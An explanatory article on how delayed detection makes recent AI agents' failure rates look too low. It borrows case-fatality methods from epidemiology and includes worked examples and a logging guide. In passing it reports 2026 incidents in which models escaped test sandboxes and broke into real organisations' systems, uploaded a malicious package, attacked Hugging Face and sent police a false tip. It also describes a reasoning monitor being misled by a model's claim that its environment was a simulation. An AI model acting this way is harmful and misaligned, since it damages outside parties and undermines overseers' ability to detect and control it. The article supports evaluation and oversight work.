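# Estimating the failure rates of recent AI agents when evaluation is incomplete

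## What is missing when a recent model's failures are counted

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as changing a program or processing a shop's returns. Its failure rate is the share of its work that goes wrong. Developers and their customers use this rate to decide whether to release a model, how much human checking its work needs, and whether a new version improves on the old one. The rate is easy to measure on a benchmark with automatic grading, because every task is graded within minutes. Work in real use is harder to grade. A faulty code change can sit in a project for months before it breaks anything, and nobody may ever read the log of an agent's run. The known failures are therefore only some of the total at any given time. The count is usually least complete for the newest model, because its failures have had the least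 time to show up.

Epidemiologists face this problem early in an epidemic. Dividing deaths so far by confirmed cases so far underestimates the risk of death, because many patients fell ill only days ago and some of them will die later. *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (Kobayashi, Jung and colleagues, 2020) reports that in Hubei province in February 2020, this simple division gave a risk of 2.5% among confirmed cases. Adjusting for the time from first symptoms to death raised the estimate to 18%, though it was still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% to 81%. Software engineers face a similar problem with "dormant defects", bugs that are discovered several releases after they were introduced. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020) points out that until then, records list the affected code as free of defects, and that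 this affects the most recent releases most.

### From production to a recorded failure

Suppose an agent writes a code change on 1 March and a maintainer merges it that day. The merged change is one *output*, a unit of the agent's work that someone counts as a success or failure. A completed run on some other task could also be an output. The change has a bug that crashes the program on an empty file, but nobody opens an empty file until 20 April. That user complains, and on 25 April the maintainer traces the crash to the agent's change and logs a failure. The *detection delay*, the time from when the agent produces an output to when someone records its failure, is 55 days. A *model generation* is all the outputs of one model version, or of a named group of versions.

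Now suppose an analyst calculates the agent's failure rate using only what was known by 31 March, the *data cut*. The change has had 30 days of *follow-up time*, the time between its production and the data cut, and no failure has been logged for it. The analyst's *simple rate* is the number of failures known at the data cut divided by all outputs produced, so the faulty change is counted in the denominator but not the numerator. The analyst probably wanted the *eventual failure rate*, which is the share of outputs that would be logged as failures if someone followed every output for long enough.

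Both rates depend on what is logged as a failure, and practice varies a lot. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tabulated the choices made in published studies of merged agent code. One study checked the code after three days, one week and three weeks, while another followed it for up to a year. Some studies counted any change to a line, and others counted verified fixes. Figures from studies that differ in these ways estimate different things.

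A failure can be missing from the count at the data cut for four reasons. The output may have had too little follow-up time, as here. Nobody may have reviewed it yet. Someone may have recorded the failure, but the record hasn't reached whoever is counting. Or a reviewer may have mistaken the output for a success.

Outputs that nobody has yet checked form the *evaluation backlog*, which can include old outputs as well as new ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs of its Claude models, which began on 23 July after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. In six of the runs, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a model had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April.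 More follow-up time would not obviously have helped, because the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and finding the incidents required reading the transcripts. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its first scan had left out a set of transcripts with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company found only in August.

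The same events show the lag between recording and reporting. Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July, told its evaluation partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. An outsider who counted from public statements on 28 July would have found none of them. The gap was longer for the fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, made public on 9 September. The same lag can occur inside a company, for instance when a support team's complaints reach the engineers' bug tracker only once a month.

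The remaining uncounted failures are those that a reviewer examined but missed. *Detector sensitivity* is the share of real failures that a reviewer or monitor recognises, and it can be well below 100%. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) includes a comparison on 260 review tasks with known bugs, in which Claude Opus 5.5 caught 81.5% of the bugs when it worked inside Anthropic's purpose-built review software and 73.8% when asked for a review directly. Sensitivity can also be lowest for the most serious failures. Anthropic tested new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, on its own incidents. They would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, because the model's reasoning described the environment as a simulation and the monitor's verdict followed that description.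 Missed failures are hard to spot afterwards because they look the same in the data as reviewed successes.

Short follow-up, a backlog and slow reporting can hide failures but cannot add false ones. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021) makes this point about bug records, noting that once someone has fixed a defect, no later discovery can reclassify the code that contained it as defect-free. If these were the only problems, the simple rate would be a lower bound on the true rate, apart from chance. But imperfect detectors can raise false alarms as well as miss failures, so the simple rate can also be too high.

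### Censored, truncated or never evaluated

Statisticians have separate names for kinds of missing data that look alike in a spreadsheet. An output is *right-censored* when the analyst knows that it has not failed so far but not what happens to it later. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines of agent and human code from 2,794 merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a project accepted). They tracked each line from its merge until someone first modified it or until 31 December 2025. Lines still untouched on that date are right-censored. Half of these had at least 218 days of follow-up, so they provide a good deal of information, but none about what happened after that date. The event measured is a modification, which need not mean a defect, since people also edit code to extend it.

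*Right truncation* is worse because the data include only failures already recorded, so slow failures are missing altogether. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, took a snapshot of 20 software repositories at the start of 2025 and collected all 2,457 bugs in it that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Bugs in the snapshot that were still unfixed in July 2026 are missing from the data. From the pace of the fixes, they estimated that the maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the snapshot's bugs within five years, so the data include less than half of those. These were bugs in existing projects, not specifically in agents' work, but a company's incident log also lists only the failures that have surfaced.

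An analyst can tell censoring from truncation by checking whether the data has a row for every output or only for every failure. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) warns that deleting the censored rows can turn censoring into truncation, which is the worse problem. The remaining delays are then too short on average, because the slow cases are the ones still open at the data cutoff.

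In a *missing evaluation*, the output is complete but nobody has judged it. Anthropic's unread transcripts were like this, and some were months old. With a censored output, the analyst knows that no failure had come to light by a certain age. If failures only come to light when someone reads the transcript, the age of an unread one provides no such information.

Censoring does not by itself bias an estimate. If nobody touched a line of code for 218 days, survival analysis, the branch of statistics for times until an event, uses it as evidence about those 218 days only. Bias arises when someone counts the censored output as a permanent success. AI agents make this mistake too. *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), a test of research agents on medical prediction tasks, lists a run on cancer-registry data in which the agent labelled patients as survivors at 24, 48 and 60 months although their follow-up had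 ended earlier. In two runs on another dataset, a different agent made the opposite mistake and treated every censored patient as having had the event. Leaving censored cases out is not safe either. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025), a tutorial on loan defaults, calls this an inefficient use of data and a serious risk to the model when the censored group is large.

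The same tutorial states that the time when follow-up ends must be independent of the time when the event would have occurred. A data cut on a fixed calendar date will usually meet this condition, but other endings may not. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports 500 attempted runs in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Of these, 163 reached an outcome and 145 hit a fixed step limit. The paper treats the 145 as censored because the benchmark imposes that limit on every run. The other 192 stopped because the program that reads the agent's commands could not parse its malformed output. Malformed output plausibly goes with hard tasks and poor chances of success, so calling those runs censored would misrepresent failures as runs that merely ended too soon. The paper excludes them from its main analysis, but someone computing a failure rate would have more reason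 to count them as failures.

### An invented example

In an invented example, an older model generation has produced 10,000 outputs, each followed for 180 days, and 200 of them (2%) have failed. Of those failures, 40% were known by the time the outputs were 30 days old, 60% by day 60, 75% by day 90 and all of them by day 180. The share of eventual failures known by each output age is the generation's *delay curve*. A new generation has also produced 10,000 outputs and has the same failure rate and delay curve, but its outputs are younger.

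| Generation | Outputs | Age at data cut | Eventual failures | Share known by that age | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10,000 | 180 days | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| New | 2,000 | 90 days | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| New | 3,000 | 60 days | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| New | 5,000 | 30 days | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| New, all | 10,000 | 30 to 90 days | 200 | 53% | 106 |

The new generation's simple rate is 106 out of 10,000, or 1.06%. Its eventual failure rate is still 2%, the same as the older generation's, but the simple rate makes it look as if the developer has nearly halved it. The *maturity factor* is the expected value of the simple rate divided by the eventual failure rate, which is 0.53 here. A factor of 1 would mean that delay no longer lowers the simple rate.

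A significance test does not protect against this illusion. For 200 and 106 failures in 10,000 outputs each, the usual test for two proportions gives a probability of under one in a million that a difference this large would arise by chance. That result is correct, because the difference is not due to chance. Comparing outputs of equal age exposes the illusion. When the older generation's outputs were 30 days old, 0.8% of them had a known failure (40% of 2%). Of the new generation's 5,000 outputs that are 30 days old, 40 have a known failure, which is also 0.8%.

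If the developer stopped producing outputs and waited, the new generation's simple rate would climb from 1.06% to 2% without any change in the model. Kobayashi and colleagues caution against reading such a rise during an epidemic as a sign that the virus has become more dangerous. A team watching its dashboard could make the same mistake and conclude that its agent was getting worse.

The problem in the example may also affect a published result. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) divides the period of agent activity in each of its Python repositories into four quarters. It reports that the share of agents' pull requests linked to a later bug fell over time, and suggests better models and more experienced reviewers as possible reasons. However, its method links a change to a bug only once someone has fixed the bug, and later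 changes within a repository had less time for that before data collection ended on 20 November 2025. The paper's discussion of threats to validity does not mention this. Shorter follow-up probably doesn't explain the whole decline, because it should affect the fourth quarter most, and the only statistically significant drop came between the second and third. Nobody can say how much it does explain without the ages of the pull requests. The paper's comparison of agents with humans within the same quarter is more reliable, because both groups had roughly the same time for bugs to surface.

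### What the rate is for

How much the gap matters depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to deploy the new generation needs to know its eventual failure rate, and a cautious upper limit is probably more useful to them than a best guess. If the organisation tolerates at most 1.5%, the simple rate of 1.06% would make a model with a true rate of 2% look acceptable. When some outputs are still in the backlog, *worst-case bounds* give the lowest and highest possible failure rates without assuming anything about those outputs. They are calculated by counting all the unchecked outputs first as successes, then as failures.

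Whether the new model is better than the old one is in some ways an easier question. Answering it doesn't require the eventual failure rates, only outputs of the same age that people have checked in the same way. Over the first 30 days, the rate is 0.8% for both models, so the comparison shows no difference for that period. Its precision depends on the *effective sample*, the number of fully followed outputs that would carry as much information as the partly followed ones. For the new model, that number is below 10,000.

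A support team or an insurer may instead want to know how many failures are still to come from outputs that users already have. In the example, that number is 94 for the newer generation and zero for the older one, which has the same true failure rate and the same number of outputs.

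## How far the simple rate falls short

An analyst can calculate the maturity factor from the delay curve and the age of each output at the data cut, without knowing the eventual failure rate. In the invented example, the factor was 0.53 for the new model generation.

### Calculating the maturity factor

Take one output that is 30 days old. The chance that it will eventually fail is the eventual failure rate, p. If it is a failure, the chance that someone has recorded it by now is the delay curve's value at 30 days, F(30), which is 40% in the example. The chance that this output is among the known failures is therefore p × F(30), or 0.8%. Adding up these chances over all outputs gives the expected number of known failures, and dividing by the number of outputs gives the expected simple rate. Every term contains p, so it can be taken outside the sum:

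expected simple rate = p × (average of F(age) over all outputs)

The maturity factor is the expected simple rate divided by p, so it equals that average. For the new generation it is

(2,000 × 0.75 + 3,000 × 0.60 + 5,000 × 0.40) / 10,000 = 5,300 / 10,000 = 0.53

Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues derived the same quantity for deaths in an epidemic and called it the "factor of underestimation" (*Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, 2009). Dividing the simple rate by this factor gives the eventual rate (1.06% / 0.53 = 2%), if the delay curve is reliable.

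The derivation assumes that p is the same for outputs of every age. Suppose instead that users gave the agent harder work in the last month, so that the 5,000 youngest outputs fail at 3% and the others at 1%. There are still 200 eventual failures, but more of them are in the youngest group, so only 93 are known at the data cut instead of 106. Dividing the simple rate of 0.93% by 0.53 then gives about 1.75%, which is below the true rate of 2%.

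Changes in the true rate can also produce false trends, even after a correction for delay. Qu, Lee and Lam (2022), in *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time*, simulated 200 days of an epidemic under six patterns of fatality. In one pattern, the true rate fell for 120 days and then rose, but both the simple rate and the delay-corrected rate rose early and then stayed roughly flat. When the true rate was constant, the corrected rate was nearly unbiased. A developer who updates a model without renaming it could cause similar false trends, so it is safer to treat the updated version as a separate generation.

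### Steady and growing production

Two simple formulas show roughly how large the bias is. Both assume exponentially distributed delays, so the same fraction of the still-hidden failures is discovered each day. If the mean delay is m days, the delay curve is F(x) = 1 − exp(−x/m). With m = 60, 39% of failures are known by day 30, 63% by day 60 and 95% by day 180, which is close to the curve in the running example.

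Suppose the developer released a model a days ago and it has produced the same number of outputs every day since. The ages are then spread evenly between 0 and a, and averaging the delay curve over them gives

maturity factor = 1 − (m/a)(1 − exp(−a/m))

With m = 60, this is about 0.21 after 30 days, 0.37 after 60 days and 0.68 after 180 days. The factor rises slowly because new outputs keep joining the total. At 180 days, 95% of the failures in the first outputs are known, but only 68% of those in the generation as a whole. Once a is much longer than m, the shortfall is roughly m/a, so the factor reaches 0.9 after about ten times the mean delay, which is 600 days here. By then the developer may well have replaced the model.

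Reading the delay curve at the average age of the outputs saves work, but it gives too high a factor whenever the curve rises quickly at first and then flattens. After 180 days of steady production, the average age is 90 days. The curve's value at 90 days is 0.78, but the correct factor is 0.68.

The second formula is for production that has been growing exponentially for a long time at rate r per day:

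maturity factor = 1/(1 + rm)

The rate r is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the doubling time. If volume doubles every 90 days and m = 60, then rm is about 0.46 and the factor is about 0.68. If volume doubles every 30 days, the factor drops to 0.42. The formula doesn't depend on time, so waiting doesn't help while growth continues, and a simple rate that has been stable for months can still be a third too low. Genome Biology (2003) similarly reported, during the outbreak of SARS, then a new viral pneumonia, that the official fatality figures could be expected to approach the true rate only if the daily numbers of cases and deaths levelled off.

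The error in the simple rate depends on the spread of the delays as well as their mean. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) gives a rule of thumb in which every death is reported exactly three weeks after the case and cases double every two weeks. The simple rate is then too low by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. With exponentially distributed delays of the same mean, the formula above gives a factor of only about 2.0, because some deaths are reported quickly, before the number of cases has grown much. Lipsitch and colleagues call their rule a heuristic for this reason.

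### Why newer generations look better

Faster growth makes a generation's outputs younger on average. Ninety days after release, a model with steady production and a mean delay of 60 days has a maturity factor of 0.48. If production has instead doubled every 30 days since release, the factor is 0.35, because more than half of the model's outputs are less than 30 days old.

Replacing models quickly also makes the bias worse, because a model released a month ago has no output more than a month old. In the table, a developer replaces its model on a regular schedule, every generation has a true failure rate of 2%, production is steady, and the mean delay is 60 days. All the rates come from the same data cut, just before the next release.

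| Generation | Simple rate, new model every 90 days | Simple rate, new model every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Three before the newest | 1.99% | 1.65% |
| Two before the newest | 1.95% | 1.42% |
| One before the newest | 1.77% | 1.05% |
| Newest | 0.96% | 0.43% |

Both columns show steady improvement, although the agents did not improve. When a new model comes out every 90 days, nearly all of the false improvement is in the newest generation, and an analyst could avoid most of it by leaving that generation out. When a new model comes out every 30 days, evaluation is visibly incomplete even for the generation three before the newest, and the newest seems to fail about a quarter as often as that earlier generation.

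Some teams divide the failures recorded this month by the outputs produced this month, which can give a rate that is too low or too high. Overton, Webb and colleagues (2022), in *Novel methods for estimating the instantaneous and overall COVID-19 case fatality risk*, explain that the equivalent ratio for an epidemic is too low while cases are growing and too high while they are falling. Failures recorded this month come mostly from earlier outputs, so the ratio is too high for an outgoing model, which produced more outputs in the past. Suppose two models have a true failure rate of 2% and a mean delay of 60 days before a failure is recorded. The monthly ratio will be about 1.4% for a model whose volume has long been doubling every 90 days, and about 3.7% for one whose volume has long been halving over the same interval. A team that compares these ratios could easily decide to switch to the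 growing model sooner.

### Fatality rates early in an epidemic

On 7 May 2003, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned in a statement that the simple rate understated the death rate from SARS. The U.S. Embassy in Tokyo's *U.N. Health Agency Puts Overall SARS Death Rate at 14-15 Percent* reproduces the statement. Officials had first put the death rate below 4% and then at 6% to 7%, according to CIDRAP's *Estimates of SARS death rates revised upward*. Dividing the 495 deaths known by 7 May by the 6,903 known cases gave 7.2%, but WHO's new estimate was 14% to 15%.

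The new estimate was too high for the world as a whole. *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2005) gives totals of 774 deaths and 8,098 cases for the epidemic, or 9.6%. WHO's overall figure matched what it had found by following individual patients in Singapore (14%) and Hong Kong (15%), while its cruder estimates for China ranged from 5% to 13%. The mix of countries probably explains much of the gap. A maturity factor corrects only for delay, so a corrected failure rate for an agent in one setting may be just as poor a guide to its work in another.

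The correction did well when Nishiura and colleagues tested it on Hong Kong's 2003 outbreak, in which 302 of 1,755 patients (17.2%) eventually died. They assumed that the time from first symptoms to death was exponentially distributed with a mean (m) of 35.9 days, estimated the growth rate of cases (r), and divided the simple rate by 1/(1 + rm). Using data only up to 27 March, they estimated a fatality rate of 18.1% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%). Three weeks later the simple rate was still only 5.3%, according to *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*.

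This test was somewhat easier than the real task would have been, because Nishiura and colleagues took the mean delay from published work. Ghani and colleagues judged that before 2 April there were too few deaths and recoveries to estimate the fatality rate from patients' outcomes, so an analyst working on 27 March would have had to borrow a delay from another disease or guess. The corrected rate was also too high very early in the outbreak.

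The lower the maturity factor, the more the corrected rate depends on the assumed delay, as estimates for the 2009 swine flu pandemic show. By 1 May the United States had 2 deaths among 399 confirmed cases (0.50%), and by 10 June Canada had 4 among 2,978 (0.13%). Nishiura and colleagues assumed a mean of 9 days from symptoms to death in both countries and corrected these rates to 1.23% and 0.18%. The implied maturity factors are about 0.41 and 0.75, and the American one is lower because a larger share of the American cases were recent. When Nishiura and colleagues varied the length and spread of the assumed delay, the American estimate ranged from 0.81% to 4.48%, but the Canadian one only from 0.16% to 0.22%.

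The problem returned with COVID-19. Overton and colleagues cite published fatality figures for Wuhan of up to 5.25% by simple division and 12.2% after allowing for unresolved cases. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* puts the time from first symptoms to a known final outcome at up to two or three weeks. It also notes that the delays observed during rapid growth are too short on average, because the long ones have not finished. An analyst who builds a delay curve from them will overestimate the maturity factor and correct too little.

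Comparing model generations of different ages is like comparing countries at different stages of an epidemic. In *Estimation of Coronavirus Disease Case-Fatality Risk in Real Time*, Ge and Sun (2020) simulated an outbreak with a true fatality rate of 3% and found that the simple rate and two versions adjusted for delay were all biased in the early stage. They advise taking each country's stage of the epidemic into account when comparing countries.

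### Counting only settled outputs

To keep unresolved outputs out of the denominator, one can divide the failures by the failures plus the confirmed successes. WHO described this method for SARS in its 2003 statement and warned that it gives too high a figure before an outbreak is over. Patients who died did so sooner, on average, than the others recovered, so deaths made up too large a share of the early cases with a known outcome.

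The size of the error for an agent's outputs depends on how many successes have been confirmed by the data cut. The new generation in the running example has 106 known failures, and 9,800 of its outputs will never fail. The table gives the settled-only rate for four different counts of confirmed successes.

| Successes confirmed | Share of all successes | Settled-only rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
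| 2,000 | 20% | 5.0% |
| 5,194 | 53% | 2.0% |
| 9,000 | 92% | 1.2% |

The first row could occur in practice. If the team counts an output as a success only after 180 days without a complaint, none of the new generation's outputs qualifies yet, since the oldest is 90 days old. The settled-only rate is correct in the third row, where the share of successes confirmed equals the maturity factor of 0.53. It is too high when a smaller share of successes than of failures has settled, and too low in the opposite case.

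Agents' failures will probably often settle before their successes. A crash or a complaint marks a failure on a particular day, but working code gives no such signal, so confirming a success takes a deliberate check or a long wait. Successes can settle first where they are easy to declare. A support desk might close every case as a success after a week without a complaint. Nearly all good outputs would then settle before most of the failures had surfaced, and some failures would be wrongly closed as successes.

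*A novel cohort analysis approach to determining the case fatality rate* reports that in an outbreak the settled-only rate usually starts very high, the simple rate starts low, and the two meet at the true value when every case is resolved. When delay is the only problem, the simple rate is too low on average. The settled-only rate is never below the simple rate, because it has the same numerator and a denominator that is no larger, but it is an upper limit on the true rate only if failures settle at least as fast as successes. Otherwise both rates can be too low, as in the last row of the table, where the simple rate is 1.06%, the settled-only rate is 1.2%, and the true rate is 2%.

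Even when failures and successes settle equally fast, the true rate can lie outside the range between the simple rate and the settled-only rate. Ghani and colleagues compared both with the outcomes of 1,606 SARS patients in Hong Kong, of whom 14.2% eventually died. For the settled-only rate to work well, they note, the daily chances of dying and of recovering must stay in proportion throughout the illness, so that the share of deaths is the same among patients whose hospital stay ends on day 5 as among those whose stay ends on day 40. The Hong Kong data came close to this on average, with a mean stay of 23 days both for patients who died and for those who were discharged. The settled-only rate was reasonable at most of the dates they examined. On 16 April, however, both rates were below the rate eventually observed, and the settled-only rate's confidence interval did not include it.

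They noticed an apparent shift in the pattern of deaths and discharges between 9 and 23 April, which may partly explain the miss. Small numbers make such misses more likely. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* calculated a settled-only rate of 14% for Wuhan in January 2020, based on 4 deaths and 25 recoveries, with a confidence interval from 3.9% to 32%. For the early weeks of an epidemic, when more than 60% of outcomes are still unknown, Ghani and colleagues recommend a range based on survival analysis instead of a single figure. In the Hong Kong data, that range contained the rate eventually observed but stayed wide until very late in the epidemic.

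## How long agent failures take to come to light, and what to record

Calculating a maturity factor requires a delay curve, but there is little public evidence on how long failures in agents' work take to come to light. Most of it comes from a few incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026. Bug records for human-written software go back much further and show that delays can vary widely between projects.

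### Incidents disclosed in 2026

The table covers disclosures for which the dates of the event, the developer's discovery and the publication are all known, at least to the month.

| Incident | Happened | Developer found it | Developer disclosed it | From event to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems (1 run) | January | August | 9 September | 6 to 8 months |
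| Three other Claude models enter outside systems (6 runs) | April at the earliest | 24 July | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | About a week |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October | 72 days |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim noticed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident says OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The false tip about an unsolved homicide went to the Philadelphia police. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the department's system flagged it as spam and never forwarded it, so the police were unlikely to notice the problem themselves. The department called the two-month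 delay "unacceptable".

In the Claude cases, the delay depended mostly on when somebody checked. The delays could have been shorter if Anthropic had done its July review earlier. The January run came to light while Anthropic was assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A delay curve drawn from these dates would mainly reflect when the reviews took place.

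After finding the January run, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including some from training environments and many from evaluations unrelated to security. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access and sent 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, to Claude for closer review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. By Anthropic's account, all four were already known, although the headline of The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* credits the scan with finding them. Finding them again is weak evidence of the scan's sensitivity, because there were only four and Anthropic already knew what they looked like.

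The total is now seven affected runs, but neither review provides a good denominator for a failure rate. The 141,006 runs in the July review exclude the set that contained the January run. The 481 million transcripts include many from agents that had no internet access and so could not have failed in this way. Estimating a meaningful rate would require the number of runs with access, and even then the interval would be wide because there were only seven failures.

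Later reports can also change the count. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), Anthropic described further cases, including the false tip, and judged them significantly less severe than the four break-ins. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes a White House statement that Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. METR's investigation of the break-ins covers transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, so it could find more cases.

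Disclosed incidents are a selected sample, because someone had to find and publish each one. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that remain undetected or undisclosed. People probably look harder for severe incidents than for minor ones and publicize them more, so the time these take to come to light may not be typical.

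The delays in the table are also right-truncated, so their average is too short, possibly by a lot. Suppose an agent produces the same number of outputs every day for 90 days, and its failures come to light after exponentially distributed delays that average 60 days. The failures known on day 90 will have an average delay of only about 23 days.

Future delays may also differ from those of 2026. Ghaffary reports that the US government now requires AI companies to notify affected parties, which could shorten the time between discovery and disclosure. The requirement would not speed up discovery, but better monitoring might.

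### Dormant defects in human-written software

Larger samples are available for ordinary software. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* and its 2021 successor, *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction*, cover more than 4,000 defects and 600 releases in 19 open-source projects from the Apache ecosystem. The researchers wanted to train classifiers, programs that predict which parts of a project contain defects. In their training data, each class (a unit of Java code) in each release was labelled as defective or defect-free.

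To see how many defects a recent snapshot misses, they labelled the same code twice. They set aside the later half of each project's releases and took the first two-thirds of the rest as training data. One set of labels used only what was known at the end of the training period, and the other used everything known by the end of the project. In the Avro project, the full history showed 54 defective entries. At the end of the training period, only 17 of these (31%) were known to be defective, and the other 37 looked defect-free.

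This share is in effect a maturity factor for defective code. It ranged from 18% in the Tajo project to 98% in Chukwa, with a median of 54%. The 2021 paper lists these percentages under the heading "Loss", but judging by the paper's counts, they are the shares already visible. Avro's loss is 69% by the paper's formula. The real visible shares may be lower, because the full history can also be incomplete. Both papers cite the team's earlier finding that ignoring half of the releases could still leave more than a quarter of the defective classes unidentified.

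For agents, the spread across projects matters more than the median. Applying Chukwa's factor would raise the simple rate by 2%, while applying Tajo's would multiply it by more than five. Nothing in these projects indicates which factor would suit an agent's code, which may get more or less scrutiny than the work of Apache's volunteers.

In the 2020 study, classifiers had a median recall (the share of defective classes they caught) about 90% lower when trained on incomplete labels than when trained on complete ones. Their precision, the share of their warnings that were correct, did not change significantly. Evaluations based on incomplete labels also rarely identified the best classifier. Someone ranking AI agents by their recent failures could likewise misidentify the best agent.

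To address this, the 2021 study removed apparently defect-free classes from the most recent releases. The table shows the average change compared with removing nothing.

| Releases treated | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Last one | +17% | +41% |
| Last two | −1% | +67% |
| Last three | −27% | +45% |
| Last four | −39% | +29% |

Treating one release improved both measures, but treating more soon hurt precision. The researchers attribute the worse results to having less and older training data. The 2020 version left out the last release altogether and reported gains of about 30% in recall and several combined measures.

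Only the 2020 approach is suitable for estimating a failure rate. Removing only the young outputs that appear successful keeps every young failure in the numerator but takes most young outputs out of the denominator. In the running example, the new generation has 2,000 outputs that are 90 days old and 8,000 younger ones. Dropping the younger outputs with no known failure would leave 106 failures among 2,076 outputs, or 5.1%, when the true rate is 2%. The analyst should drop all the younger outputs, including those that have already failed.

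It is also better to define "recent" in days than in releases. The Connectors project published 118 releases over 3,311 days, or about one every four weeks. Bookkeeper published 22 over 2,880 days, more than four months apart on average. Dropping the last release would therefore remove very different amounts of history from the two projects. Dropping each agent's newest model generation would have the same problem.

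### Results that arrive after the next model

When developers replace their models quickly, waiting for complete data can mean that the results describe an outdated model. By the time Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5's break-in on 9 September, it already had newer models to compare. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, against roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about how far these simulations apply to real situations. Still, applying the Mythos 5 result to its successors would probably overestimate their failure rates.

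Outside reviews can take longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. They worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight.

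A late result about an old model can still be useful. If the old model's outputs have been followed for long enough, the delay curve for its failures can help correct the failure count for the current model, provided someone kept the necessary dates.

### Keeping the record

Before collecting any data, the team should write down what it will count as a failure, because the results can depend heavily on that choice. In July, for example, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which models don't behave as intended. After a fuller analysis in September, it concluded that the models' actions had been misaligned. A count of alignment failures based on these judgements would have risen without any new runs. The count also depends on how severe an incident must be to qualify. The false police tip is a failure under a broad definition, but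 not under one limited to break-ins. If the team reclassifies an incident, it can keep the first classification in the log and add the new one with its own date.

The unit for counting failures also needs a fixed definition. Anthropic's seven affected runs make up four incidents, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four separate runs. Counting by incident makes the four models look equally prone to failure, even though Opus 4.7 failed in four runs and the others in one each. If the denominator is the number of runs, the numerator should be the number of affected runs.

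The starting date can be when the agent finished the output or when someone put it to use, as long as it is chosen the same way for every output. Finding this date afterwards can be difficult. In the Apache projects, the bug tracker had a field for the versions that a defect affected, but the share of defects with it filled in ranged from 14% to 93%. For the others, the researchers traced the lines changed in a fix back to the edit that had introduced them. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* notes that this method cannot trace bugs that programmers fix by adding new code. Recording which output caused a failure is much easier when someone first diagnoses it.

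The log should have one row for every output, including those with no known problem. A few invented rows show the main fields.

| Output | Model version | Produced | Reviewed | Reason for review | Failure detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2 August | 9 August | Random check | None found |
| B | 2.0 | 2 August | 25 September | User complaint | 25 September |
| C | 2.0 | 1 September | Not reviewed | – | Unknown |
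| D | 2.1 | 1 October | 20 October | Similar failure elsewhere | 20 October |

If the team leaves output C's last field blank, or fills in "none", an analyst may later mistake the output for a success. The reason for the review matters because outputs that prompted a complaint fail far more often than outputs picked at random. An analyst who pools the two groups to estimate the failure rate of unreviewed work will probably overestimate it. The team should also record what each review looked for. Anthropic's July review searched for signs that Claude had reached the internet, so a run that passed it could still have failed in some other way.

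A failure log needs a detection date for each failure, separate from the repair date. Both Apache studies used only bug reports that developers had closed with a fix, so they left out known but unfixed defects. A team that takes its failure dates from a list of completed repairs could miss unfixed failures in the same way. Recording when each entry was added to the log is also worthwhile, because it lets an analyst reconstruct what the team knew on any earlier day.

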